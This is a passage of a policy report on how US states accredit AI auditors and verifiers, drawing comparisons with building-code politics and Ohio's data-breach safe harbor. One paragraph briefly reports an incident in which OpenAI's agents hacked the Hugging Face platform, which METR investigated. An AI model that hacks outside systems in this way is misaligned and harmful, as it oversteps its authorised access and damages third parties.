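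TechNet warned of a patchwork of state definitions of best practice. It objected in particular to a California definition of "substantially exceeds compliance", which was dropped along with the advanced standard. The act directs the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards as far as practicable, and to accept audits companies obtained to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This should reduce duplicate work, but California will still have its own list of approved verifiers.

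California's Department of Technology already advises the legislature on updating the definitions in SB 53, the frontier AI law, and had raised the concern that a separate commission would produce competing recommendations. Because the department is part of the Government Operations Agency, one official now supervises both tasks.

Supporters wanted to keep technical detail out of the statute because it could become obsolete before anyone applied it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the commission as a standing body that would develop and update standards through independent experts. The final act contains no technical detail and does not require any public body to write any. The agency must keep its criteria for verifiers up to date, while the verifiers remain responsible for the tests of AI systems.

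One argument for this arrangement is that researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers of advanced models, so an official test adopted in 2027 could lock in a poor method. If several IVOs use different tests, legislators can compare the tests using the annual reports IVOs must file. The comparison may be limited, because IVOs can redact trade secrets and need only summarize their methods. It would be more useful if companies did not also choose their own verifiers.

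By the final vote, Senate staff listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. The group thought a state scheme was premature and wanted California to rely on international accreditation. It also feared that the clause on lawsuits would turn voluntary audits into an expectation. A jury might wonder why a company never got an audit, although the act bars liability based solely on failing to follow a standard.

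### The auditor registry

Industry groups had helped make the case for regulating auditors. In 2025, California legislators put independent audit requirements into several AI bills, including the chatbot law SB 243 and the frontier law SB 53, but removed them before the final votes. In a letter that year, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They argued that auditors needed credentials, professional duties and clear standards before anyone could rely on their reports.

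Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, addresses part of that complaint. From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must file a standard operating procedure that lists the standards they use and the basis for any claims about accuracy. The agency will publish each procedure with trade secrets redacted, and the public can report misconduct. An earlier draft would have started the registry in 2027.

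The independence rules resemble those for accountants:

- Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment.
- They may not audit a system they designed, built or operated for the client.
- Staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit.
- Staff who had a major role in the audited subject at the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

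The draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final text dropped this restriction. The change matters because developers want to hire people who can test advanced models, and an auditor who hopes for a job offer has a reason to soften criticism of the client.

AB 1405 requires audits to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the auditor chooses the method where no standard exists. The client receives a report that must describe the audit's limitations and any gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a company can keep an unfavorable one private and hire another auditor the following year.

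Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the independence and reporting requirements. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which may have to decide whether a firm knew enough about machine learning.

The registry could also leave out the auditors who matter most for frontier models. It covers audits of internal controls, so an organization that only tests whether a model can help build a weapon does not appear to need to register. That organization would face California's independence rules only if it chose to become an independent verification organization under SB 813.

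Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the program. The agency put that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors split even the lower figure equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. An accounting firm could pass that on to its clients, but a university laboratory might leave the market.

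### Illinois orders an audit every year

Illinois is the state that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. From 2028, the auditor must check annually whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's method, and list its personnel and their conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

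Legislators required audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers specifically to the standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes for audits of financial statements. They cover matters such as planning, evidence, documentation and independence, most of which would suit an AI audit well enough, but they don't cover how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

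The accountants' institute also publishes attestation standards, which govern reports on subjects other than financial statements. These require suitable criteria, meaning criteria specific enough that different auditors would measure the same thing in much the same way. An Illinois developer's framework is a large part of what its auditor must check, so vague promises in the framework weaken the audit. An auditor can count answers to check a promise that a model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, but if the developer promises "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate or report that the promise can't be checked.

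Standards do exist for auditing how companies manage AI. Certification firms already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO and IEC published requirements for those firms, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. An Illinois auditor could use these standards to assess whether a developer assigns responsibilities and keeps records. The trade associations' phrase "virtually non-existent" was also an exaggeration, since auditors have produced bias reports for New York employers since 2023, and Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, supported SB 813. But there is no accepted standard for measuring dangerous capabilities. NIST's guide to measuring uplift is still a draft, and it will be voluntary.

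The phrase in the Illinois law therefore refers to standards that are only partly written. The first firms to audit frontier developers will probably fill in the rest, because a method that several of them use for a few years will start to look generally accepted. Illinois's attorney general will see every report and could publish guidance if two auditors treated the same kind of promise differently, but SB 315's audit clause doesn't require such guidance.

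### When the audited company pays

SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", provided that no payment depends on the result. AB 1405 likewise doesn't treat reasonable compensation as a conflict of interest in itself. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor. These rules prevent a company from paying only for a pass, but an auditor may still worry about next year's contract. Only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under the Illinois law, and an auditor with three of them as clients would lose a third of that business by offending one.

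Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with 473 plants. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then cut pollution.

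California or Illinois could easily copy the fee pool, since New York already bills large developers for the cost of its AI office. Assigning auditors at random would be harder while few organizations can do the work. Rechecking their results would be harder still. The technicians in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but two evaluators may disagree about a model's danger only because they used different tests.

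Evaluators can also depend on the companies they audit for more than money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR's investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that they softened their findings, but it does show that an evaluator may need the audited company's goodwill to do the work at all. SB 813 bars operational dependence on the company, and the agency will have to decide whether free computing counts.

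Anthropic, which would itself be subject to such audits, proposed in June 2026 that the law require developers to hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, could see unredacted risk reports, and would publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. California's registry rules, by contrast, let the client keep the report private. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

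### Proposals in other states and in Congress

In its July 2026 letter against SB 813, TechNet listed frameworks that other states were pursuing, including a proposal for IVOs in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot program in Connecticut (SB 5). Each was drafted separately, and TechNet expected their ideas of best practice to conflict. A verifier approved in Ohio would not automatically be recognized in California, although California's agency could accept its reports if they met California's requirements.

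The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would give verifiers more to judge. Large frontier developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. A federal center would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their results and discipline those that broke the rules. It could also refer cases to the US attorney general.

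An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. An IVO under the federal draft would also assess whether the framework was adequate, along with the developer's governance and safeguards. Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know about, but without a fixed measure of it, the IVO would have to supply its own. The center could develop guidelines, but they would be voluntary.

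The discussion draft never became law. Its sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also license verifiers and could displace audit requirements like Illinois's. That bill is still before House committees.

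## Building codes written by private associations

From 2028, an AI auditor in Illinois may have to work out what counts as accepted practice for testing a dangerous model. An American building inspector seldom has that problem, because the building code already specifies how far apart the studs can be and how the roof must attach to the walls. Private associations write most of that text as model codes, which are complete drafts that states and cities can enact. Building law has relied on this method for more than a century, so its history shows what happens when governments depend on privately written rules.

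### From fire insurers to one national code

Fire insurers wrote the first model codes because they paid when cities burned. A group of them formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866. The board published a national electrical code in 1897 and a recommended building code in 1905, according to Fine Homebuilding's *A History of U.S. Building Codes*. Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 118.00* (2013) describes the 1905 text as the first model building code in the United States. The Kansas Supreme Court refused in 1919 to accept automatic updates to the electrical code as law.

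Associations of local building officials later took over much of the drafting, and by the late twentieth century three of them divided the country. According to FMLink's *ICC begins consolidation process for single set of codes*, BOCA's codes were used mostly in the East and around the Great Lakes, ICBO's in the West and Midwest, and SBCCI's in the South. In the 1960s, a city had to adopt a model code to qualify for federal urban renewal money, which helped the codes spread.

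Builders and manufacturers who worked in more than one region had to meet different rules in each. In 1994 the three associations created the International Code Council to write a single set. It published a plumbing code in 1995 and had a complete family of codes by 2000. The council says it has been one consolidated association since February 1, 2003. By 2007, all 50 states and Washington, D.C. used its codes, according to its *30th Anniversary* timeline.

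The Council is a private nonprofit that earns much of its income from selling codes and related services. Government code officials elect its board from among themselves.

### How a window rule becomes law

Anyone may propose a change to the Council's codes. The first step is to submit the exact wording, with reasons and an estimate of the cost. An engineer might, for example, propose that new houses in cold regions have triple-pane windows. Home builders defeated a rule of this kind when the Council was preparing its 2018 codes.

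A committee appointed by the Council then hears supporters and opponents and votes on the proposal. The residential committee had 12 members in 2019, but the chair voted only to break a tie, so six of the other 11 could approve or reject a change. People who disliked the result could file a written comment, which brought the proposal back for a second hearing.

The last vote belonged to government members, which were cities, counties and state agencies that had joined the Council and named people to vote for them. Companies could testify and sit on committees but had no vote at this stage. A change needed a simple majority if the committee had approved it and two-thirds if the committee had rejected it. In 2016 the most votes cast on any proposal was 780 (International Code Council, *Code Council's Online Governmental Consensus Vote Sees Significant Increase in Participation*, 2016). With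 that turnout, the engineer would have needed 391 votes if the committee had approved the window rule and 520 if it had rejected it.

The Council publishes new editions every three years, and none has legal force until a government enacts it. States usually adopt a named edition, which avoids the constitutional problems with dynamic references but leaves their codes years out of date. In 2017, when The Journalist's Resource published *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, Massachusetts still had a code derived from the 2009 edition.

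Governments can also adopt only the parts of a model code they want and amend the text, as the International Code Council stressed in a letter to a congressional committee. A state can therefore remove the window rule, and in some states a city can put it back. In other states, a single state code binds every city.

### Four seats for the home builders

In October 2019 the New York Times revealed an agreement, first signed in 2002, between the Council and the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade group representing about 140,000 builders. Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* reports that the builders got four of the 11 votes on the residential code committee and in return promised to support the code's adoption at every level of government. In 2011 the Council reorganized its committees and put the energy rules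 for houses under the same arrangement.

Four votes out of 11 are enough to make a change much harder to approve. If all four builders opposed the window rule, its supporters needed six of the seven remaining members. If they got only five, the committee rejected the proposal, and it then needed two-thirds of the government members' votes to pass. NAHB told its members in 2015 that committees had agreed with it on 81% of the 259 proposals on which it took a position. Only 6% of the proposals it opposed came through the committee hearings intact.

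Estimated energy savings fell sharply after 2011. The first figure comes from the Department of Energy, and those for 2015 and later come from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as reported in the International Code Council's *Energy Savings 2009 2021 IECC*.

| Edition of the energy code | How the Council decided on it | Estimated saving for a new house |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2012 | One 15-member committee, then a vote of officials | 32% off energy costs for the two together, compared with 2006 |
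| 2015 | Residential committee with four builder seats, then a vote of officials | 0.87% more |
| 2018 | The same | 1.91% more |
| 2021 | The same committee, but record turnout among officials | 8% to 14% more |

Some slowdown was likely after a 32% cut, since the cheapest improvements tend to come first. This does not seem to be the whole explanation. For the 2021 edition, the committee still had its four builder seats, but enough officials voted to overrule it, and the estimated savings rose again.

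NAHB's chairman, Greg Ugalde, replied that the four members made up their own minds and did not vote as a bloc. He also defended the association's resistance to rules that add more to the price of a house than they return, a fair concern in a country short of affordable homes. The Council pointed out that industry held a minority on every committee and had no vote in the final decision. Neither reply addresses the two-thirds rule, which gave a committee's rejection weight even after the committee had finished its work.

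The builders had leverage because states can choose another code, or none. Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, told the Times that the builders had taken the Council "hostage" by threatening to promote other codes. A private drafter depends on governments to adopt its work, and NAHB has lobbyists where governments make that decision.

Timothy Ballo, a lawyer at the environmental law firm Earthjustice, had heard rumors of the agreement and knew that many members of the Council's board were public employees. He sent them open-records requests until the Council let him read the document and take notes. Earthjustice then kept quiet for about two years because it feared discrediting the only code process there was. A Council vice president insisted that the agreement was common knowledge in the field but conceded that the Council had never published it.

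### Local officials vote in large numbers

Supporters of the energy code were already recruiting voters when the Times story appeared, a few weeks before the next vote began. Until the 2016 cycle, officials could vote on the code only by attending a conference that lasted about two weeks, according to Canary Media's *How a suburban Chicago mayor helped inspire the biggest jump in building*. Few small towns could spare anyone for that. Online voting removed the obstacle, and efficiency groups, including the coalition described in the New Buildings Institute's *Local Governments Vote Resoundingly for Improved Efficiency in National Model Energy Code*, contacted mayors and sustainability offices to explain who could vote.

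In the International Code Council's 2019 cycle, 641 government members with 2,026 voting representatives cast 241,532 votes, according to the Council's *Energy Voter Tabulation* (2020). That was about 50% more than the 162,000 votes cast in 2016. NRDC's *The 2021 Energy Code Is Final* put the increase at four to five times, which the Council's totals don't support. Officials overturned nearly 30 committee recommendations, according to Energy News Network's *How a suburban Chicago mayor helped inspire the biggest jump in building* (2020).

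NAHB appealed, blaming a single coalition's recruitment for a 60% increase in the number of eligible voters and arguing that this undermined a process meant to be balanced. In a second filing, it objected that one city could multiply its votes by registering several agencies, and gave Boston as an example. The membership rules plainly allowed this, but the complaint was odd coming from an organization that held guaranteed seats on the committee. The Council let the vote stand, but in 2020 its board removed a few of the approved provisions, including wiring for electric cars, as outside the code's scope.

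In March 2021 the board of the International Code Council moved the energy code to the Council's process for developing standards, in which committees decide and government members have no final vote (International Code Council, 2021). *ICC Makes Controversial Change* (Gonchar, 2021) described this as a shift of power from thousands of officials to committees that the board appoints, with seats for trade groups and other interests. A table in the Council's *Advancing Energy Efficiency* compares the two procedures, giving governments "the final vote" under the old one and "a leading voice" under the new one.

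The Council said it made the change because a standards process allows more in-depth work than a yes-or-no vote on each proposal. Builder groups saw the change as protection against climate campaigners and civil servants, S&P Global reported. More than 200 people and organizations had commented during three weeks over the winter holidays, and over 75% opposed the change, according to the Institute for Market Transformation's *ICC Eliminates Governmental Voting in Model Energy Code*. Most of the opponents were local governments, but the board went ahead with the change.

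The new committees, which critics had expected industry to control, produced a draft for 2024 that required new buildings to be ready for electric appliances, solar panels and car chargers. Five organizations appealed: two gas associations, the heating and cooling manufacturers, office and apartment owners acting jointly, and a regional group of the International Code Council's own members. The Council's *2024 IECC Appeals Board Report* (2024) records three days of hearings in February. The American Gas Association (2024) then urged the Council's board to reverse what the appeals panel had recommended.

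Staff advised the board to settle the legal questions without disturbing the consensus the committees had reached, according to the International Code Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The International Code Council's *2024 IECC Report of Board Actions* (2024) shows that on March 18 the board instead upheld five of the nine appeals, by votes ranging from 10 to 7 to 13 to 5. It reasoned that the code's statement of intent covered only energy conservation, so measures aimed at greenhouse gases belonged in an appendix, which has no effect unless a state adopts it. The board also voted 18 to 0 to move model rules for all-electric buildings out of the code entirely, because courts might find that federal law preempted them.

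The decision was not simply a victory of industry over the public, since every member of the board was a government official and some manufacturers' own trade association opposed it. NEMA (2024), which represents electrical manufacturers that sell the equipment the deleted rules would have required, objected that a few people had overturned the wishes of many. The Department of Energy still estimated that the 2024 edition would save between 7% and 8% of a new home's energy. But final authority over the code had moved twice in five years, first from the officials who voted to the committees and then, on the disputed items, to the board. No state legislature had voted on either change, although many state laws relied on the result.

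### The sprinkler rule that states struck out

Builders lost an earlier vote, on home sprinklers, but still got the outcome they wanted. In 2008, after many fire officials traveled to the Council's meeting, nearly three-quarters of voters supported requiring automatic sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses. The rule appeared in the 2009 residential code and was to apply from January 2011.

Fire services argued that people are far less likely to die in a house fire if the house has sprinklers. Builders answered that smoke alarms had already made new houses safe and that sprinklers would add thousands of dollars to the price. The builders took that argument to state capitols, where the fire chiefs' majority at the Council carried no authority. California and Maryland adopted the requirement statewide, while Texas barred its cities from imposing one. Pennsylvania adopted the requirement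 with the rest of the code, then repealed it in 2011 in an act that also required two-thirds of the state's code review council to approve future changes. By 2016, the news organization ProPublica had counted at least 25 states where housing groups had helped block the mandate.

Home Innovation Research Labs' *Building Codes and Market Change* (2018) listed home sprinklers as an area where practice lagged behind the code, because most states and building departments had either amended the rule out or not enforced it. NAHB, which owns the laboratory, had helped to bring that about. The builders' seats helped them keep a rule out of the model code, but influence over that text had limits, because a state could remove a rule it disliked from its own code with one bill.

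### Storm damage under Florida's statewide code

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992, put 11 insurance companies out of business, and exposed years of poor construction. The technical director of the Florida Home Builders Association attributed 40% of the damage to how officials had enforced the local code, according to Pro Builder.

Florida responded with a single code that replaced local ones in March 2002. The drafters started from the Council's model codes and added stricter wind rules. Wind tends to lift a roof off its walls, so the code requires connectors and braces that carry the force from the roof down to the foundation. It also divides the state into wind zones.

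*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) tested the result with insurers' records of losses paid from 2001 to 2010. The records covered about one home in eight and included 593,663 claims. The economists combined them with wind measurements from 18 tropical storms to compare newer and older houses that had been through similar weather.

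In The Regulatory Review's *Building for Disaster*, the same researchers report that houses built to the code suffered 53% less damage and that their owners were less likely to make a claim. Counting both effects, losses fell by 72%, which implies roughly 40% fewer claims, since 0.47 times 0.6 is about 0.28.

An earlier version of the study estimated the added cost at $1.66 per square foot, or $3,254 for an average new house, and the avoided damage at $10,093 over ten years. The published version found about $6 in avoided losses for each extra dollar spent, with a payback period of about eight years. The ratio ranged from 2.67 to 7.93 depending on the sample.

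Part of the gap between new and old houses could reflect age, because every house built to the code was less than ten years old during the study and had a fairly new roof. But the researchers' working paper narrowed the gap by dividing the houses at the year 2000. The code became mandatory only in 2002, so some of the "new" houses had been built under older rules.

Newer rules do not always improve on older ones. *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage* (Dehring and Halek, 2013) found that some coastal properties built after changes to federal and state standards had more damage from Hurricane Charley in 2004 than similar houses built before. The federal flood insurance program allowed lower elevations and weaker foundations than the county's earlier code.

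### Why the same code protects some towns better

How well a building code works also depends on enforcement. The Insurance Services Office, an insurance data company, grades local building departments from 1 (best) to 10 on the strength of their codes and how well they enforce them. The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* attributes a further 15% to 25% reduction in losses to good administration and enforcement.

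Simmons and Czajkowski (2019) found that the Florida cities with the best grades were those most exposed to violent wind, and that they also tended to be urban, wealthier and better educated. A small, poor town can enact the same code as Miami and benefit less from it.

Florida could still shift local behavior. Legislators had exempted the Panhandle, in the northwest, from some of the more expensive rules, partly because people thought violent hurricanes were less likely there. The storms of 2004 and 2005 showed otherwise. A few cities then tightened their codes on their own, but the region's grades began to improve greatly after the state ended the exemption in 2007.

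### Energy codes and the electricity meter

Energy codes have a weaker record than wind codes when researchers check them against actual bills. The California Energy Commission, a state agency, wrote California's first energy code, from 1978, and promised to cut the energy used in typical buildings by at least 80%. The agency expected the new rules to add $8,000 to the cost of a detached house in Sacramento.

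Levinson (2014), in *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*, explains why the promised savings are hard to test. People who use a lot of energy may choose efficient houses, and people whose air conditioning becomes cheaper to run may use it more. A survey from a single year also cannot separate the effect of a house's age from the effect of the code it was built under, because every ten-year-old house in the survey was built in the same year.

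Economists Grant Jacobsen and Matthew Kotchen (2013) had avoided some of these problems in a study of Gainesville, Florida, which tightened its energy code in 2002. They compared utility bills from 2004 to 2006 for houses built just before and just after the change. The newer houses used 4% less electricity and 6% less natural gas. Levinson objected that they had no data on who lived in the houses, and that the houses under the stricter code were also the newest. When Kotchen later analyzed more years of Gainesville bills, the electricity saving had disappeared but the gas saving had lasted.

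Levinson used three methods to estimate how much energy California's building codes saved. He compared houses built at different times, using surveys from 2003 and 2009 and controlling for size, location and occupants. He checked how steeply electricity use rose in hot weather, and he compared the gap between new and old houses in California with the same gap in other states. His working paper found no evidence that houses built under the codes used less electricity. The published version, *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?* (Levinson 2016), concluded more cautiously that savings fell "significantly short" of the projections. Houses built after 1990 did use 10% to 15% less electricity and 25% less gas than those built before 1978, according to the American Economic Association's *Have green building codes succeeded in saving energy?* (2016). But new houses in states with much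 laxer codes showed a similar improvement.

Novan, Smith and Zhou (2022), in *Residential Building Codes Do Save Energy*, answered with hourly meter readings from 158,112 houses in Sacramento. The average house built just after 1978 used 8% to 13% less electricity for cooling than a similar one built just before, a saving they judged large enough to justify the projected cost. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because cooling is only part of a household's energy use, and cutting it by about a tenth saves energy but far less than 80%.

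None of these studies compares a privately written code with a public one. California's agency badly overestimated the effect of its own rules, and Florida's success came from a private text that the state had made stricter. The studies are better evidence that a precise rule can be checked decades later against meter readings or insurance claims.

### Codes that kept new methods out

A code that names approved materials can also exclude better ones. Oster and Quigley (1977), in *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, examined whether local codes in 1970 permitted four newer building methods and when each community had accepted them. Both depended on the chief building official's education, the extent of unionization and the size of local house-building firms, which are poor reasons for safety rules to differ.

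Other research finds codes less to blame. *Innovation in residential construction* reports that builders adopted new methods about as quickly as firms in other industries, and that the real barriers were union resistance and social change. Many builders also ignored cheaper techniques that their codes already allowed. *Building Codes and Housing* concludes that codes affect the cost of new homes much less than zoning does.

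The clearest case of deliberate obstruction involved the electrical code. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which published the code, was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. The largest maker of steel pipe and its allies paid for 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting where members would vote, and group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the steel company was not immune from an antitrust suit merely because states would later enact the code. The Council's rule that only governments cast the final vote prevents this maneuver, but the 2021 change removed that protection for the energy code.

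### Canada's publicly funded code

Canada's provinces control building law, much as American states do, but a federal agency publishes the model code. The National Research Council of Canada published the first National Building Code in 1941. Its staff support volunteer committees that include regulators, industry and other interests, and since 2022 a board of federal, provincial and territorial officials has overseen the system. Provinces adopt the code or write their own version. Anyone can download the national code for free.

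Public funding eases two pressures that shaped the American codes. The agency does not need to sell copies, and it has less reason to trade committee seats for help getting the text adopted. The provinces also help write the code they will enact.

Canada's national building code is not especially quick to take effect or especially strict. The 2020 edition came out in 2022, and provinces took more time to adopt it. The code doesn't require sprinklers in ordinary detached houses, although Vancouver, which writes its own building bylaw, has required them since 1990. Industry experts sit on the code's committees and argue about cost.

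For AI, the nearest American counterpart is NIST, which is also publicly funded. But its framework is not in a form that a state could enact as a rule, and states have no vote on it. An arrangement like Canada's would need an enactable framework and a vote for the states.

### What carries over to AI

AI standards would face almost the same politics as building codes. A company that dislikes a rule can fight it in committee, at the final vote, on appeal and again in each state, while a consumer group has to win at every stage. State legislators who adopt an outside text therefore need to know who holds the committee seats, what majority can overturn a committee's decision and who hears appeals. In Europe, campaigners have complained that JTC 21, the committee writing AI standards, does not even publish its list of participants, whereas Ballo could at least send records requests to officials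 on the Council's board.

The Council's practice of reserving the final vote for governments would be worth copying for AI, but few AI officials could cast that vote. The Council had around 8,000 voting members in 2019, most of them backed by a building, fire or planning department. New York's AI office has only just begun to hire, and Colorado's legislature funded less than one extra employee. An association of state AI officials could vote on a model code today, but a single well-staffed company could prepare more thoroughly than all of them.

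The technical conditions differ more. Engineers understand how roofs fail. They can measure the force of wind on a roof in a laboratory, test how much force a connector resists, and specify one that holds. Nobody can yet do the same for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Hiring tools are easier to test, since an auditor can calculate how often they select women and men. A precise model code for AI could reasonably begin with hiring tools and with other harms that people can count, such as a chatbot's failure to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

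Insurers had a financial reason to want the 1905 code to work, and a century later their claims records let economists measure how well Florida's code worked. AI has no comparable body of claims, and insurers have begun to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which owns the company that grades building departments, has offered insurers standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If insurers start to cover AI harms widely, they will have reason to pay for tests that predict losses, and unlike developers, they will lose money when a test is too easy.

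The largest gap between building and AI regulation is inspection. A builder needs a permit, and a town inspector can check the frame before drywall covers it. The builder cannot choose a different inspector. No state requires a permit to release an AI model, and where state law requires outside audits, as in Illinois, the developer hires the auditor. New York City's law on hiring tools had a formula and a department to enforce it, but the department waited for complaints.

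Location matters less for software than for houses. Miami needs stronger roofs than Chicago, so local amendments to a wind rule make technical sense, but the same chatbot runs in both cities. States might still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they have less reason to want different tests. Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for houses. A state that adopts a building code six years late loses some of the benefit but still regulates the same kind of object, because houses last for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period.

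A better rule for AI could protect existing users immediately, because a developer can correct every copy of a hosted model at once. Florida's building code applied only to new construction, so the state had to wait for old houses to disappear or for their owners to strengthen them.

Levinson could show that California's code fell short because utilities had metered the houses and the state had recorded who lived in them. Under SB 243, chatbot operators in California will report only how many crisis referrals they issued. To test that law, a researcher would also need to know how many users were in danger and how many of them the chatbot missed.

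## State technology standards before AI

States borrowed or wrote technical rules for data security, voting machines, household appliances and self-driving cars before they did so for AI. These rules have a shorter history than building codes, but some of the products they cover are more like AI than houses are, because a refrigerator or a payment system, like a chatbot, is much the same in every state. In each field, someone wrote the rules, states gave them legal force, and their authors later revised them. Researchers measured the results in only a few cases.

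### Ohio's defense after a data breach

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the closest precedent for the framework defenses in the Colorado and Texas AI laws. The state attorney general's office developed the bill with an advisory board of business people. The act gives a company an affirmative defense if people sue after a breach of their data and blame the company's poor security. To qualify, the company must have had and followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list. The act doesn't require companies to take any security measures.

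The text, in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies three ways to qualify:

- Any company can follow NIST's cybersecurity framework, either of two sets of NIST security controls, the federal security program for cloud services, the CIS Controls (a list of safeguards from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security) or the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards.
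- A company in a regulated field can follow all of the security rules that already apply to it, such as those for health records.
- A company can follow the payment card industry's standard, but only together with a framework that is open to any company.

A small firm can run a smaller program, because the act takes account of a company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. The defense covers only tort claims, such as negligence, so it doesn't protect a company against contract claims or regulators' actions.

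Ohio's legislators listed every accepted framework, whereas Texas's AI law also accepts recognized ones it doesn't name. The Ohio list gives companies more certainty, but the legislature has to amend it to add a new framework.

Companies can still struggle to prove that they followed a framework. The law firm Vorys noted in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company relying on one of those would probably need an expert witness.

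### One year to catch up

Ohio's list refers to the "current version" of each framework, so it is a dynamic reference. The legislature softened this by giving companies one year to conform after a final revision is published. Texas's AI defense gives companies no such period.

NIST released version 2.0 of its cybersecurity framework on February 26, 2024, so Ohio companies relying on it had until February 2025 to add the new material, including a sixth function on governance. NIST also changed the title because it now wanted every kind of organization to use the framework, but Ohio's statute still uses the old one, "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity". A judge would almost certainly accept version 2.0 as a revision of the same document, though a lawyer for the victims could still raise the difference in title. Texas courts may soon face the same question about NIST's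 AI framework.

A fixed one-year deadline can also conflict with the schedule set by a standard's writers. The card industry published version 4.0 of its security standard on March 31, 2022, let merchants use the old version until March 2024, and delayed many of the new requirements until March 2025. Ohio's rule gave merchants only until March 2023 to adopt the new version, so a shop that switched at the card industry's 2024 deadline could have lost its defense in Ohio for a year.

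Defense contractors faced a worse mismatch. In May 2024 NIST published a third revision of its controls for sensitive federal information, but the Defense Department told contractors to keep using the second. From May 2025, an Ohio contractor relying on those controls needed the third revision to qualify for the state's legal defense and the second for its federal contracts. The contractor could argue that its program still conformed "reasonably", but the act does not define that word.

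### The states that copied Ohio

| State | Year | What a company with a qualifying program gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A defense to tort claims over a breach | The framework must be on the list |
| Utah | 2021 | A similar defense | No defense if the company knew of the threat and did not act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Protection from punitive damages | No protection for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
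| Iowa | 2023 | A defense much like Ohio's | The framework must be on the list |
| Texas | 2025 | Protection from exemplary (punitive) damages | Only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Texas scaled its requirements by business size. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password rules and staff training, one with 20 to 99 needs a basic set of the CIS Controls, and one with 100 or more needs a full framework. Florida's legislature passed a broader protection in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because he thought it could leave consumers' data less secure.

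Ohio's defense rarely appears in published court decisions. Most data breach lawsuits end early, when a judge dismisses them for lack of a clear injury or the parties settle. A company can usually prove an affirmative defense only later, after handing over internal security records that it would rather keep private. The defense may still lower settlements, but the parties seldom explain how they set the amount. There is also no good estimate of whether Ohio companies suffered fewer breaches after 2018 than similar companies elsewhere.

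### Nevada adopts the card companies' rules

Nevada gave an industry standard more force than Ohio did. Five payment card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard includes requirements for encrypting card numbers and testing networks. Merchants already had to follow it under their contracts with banks.

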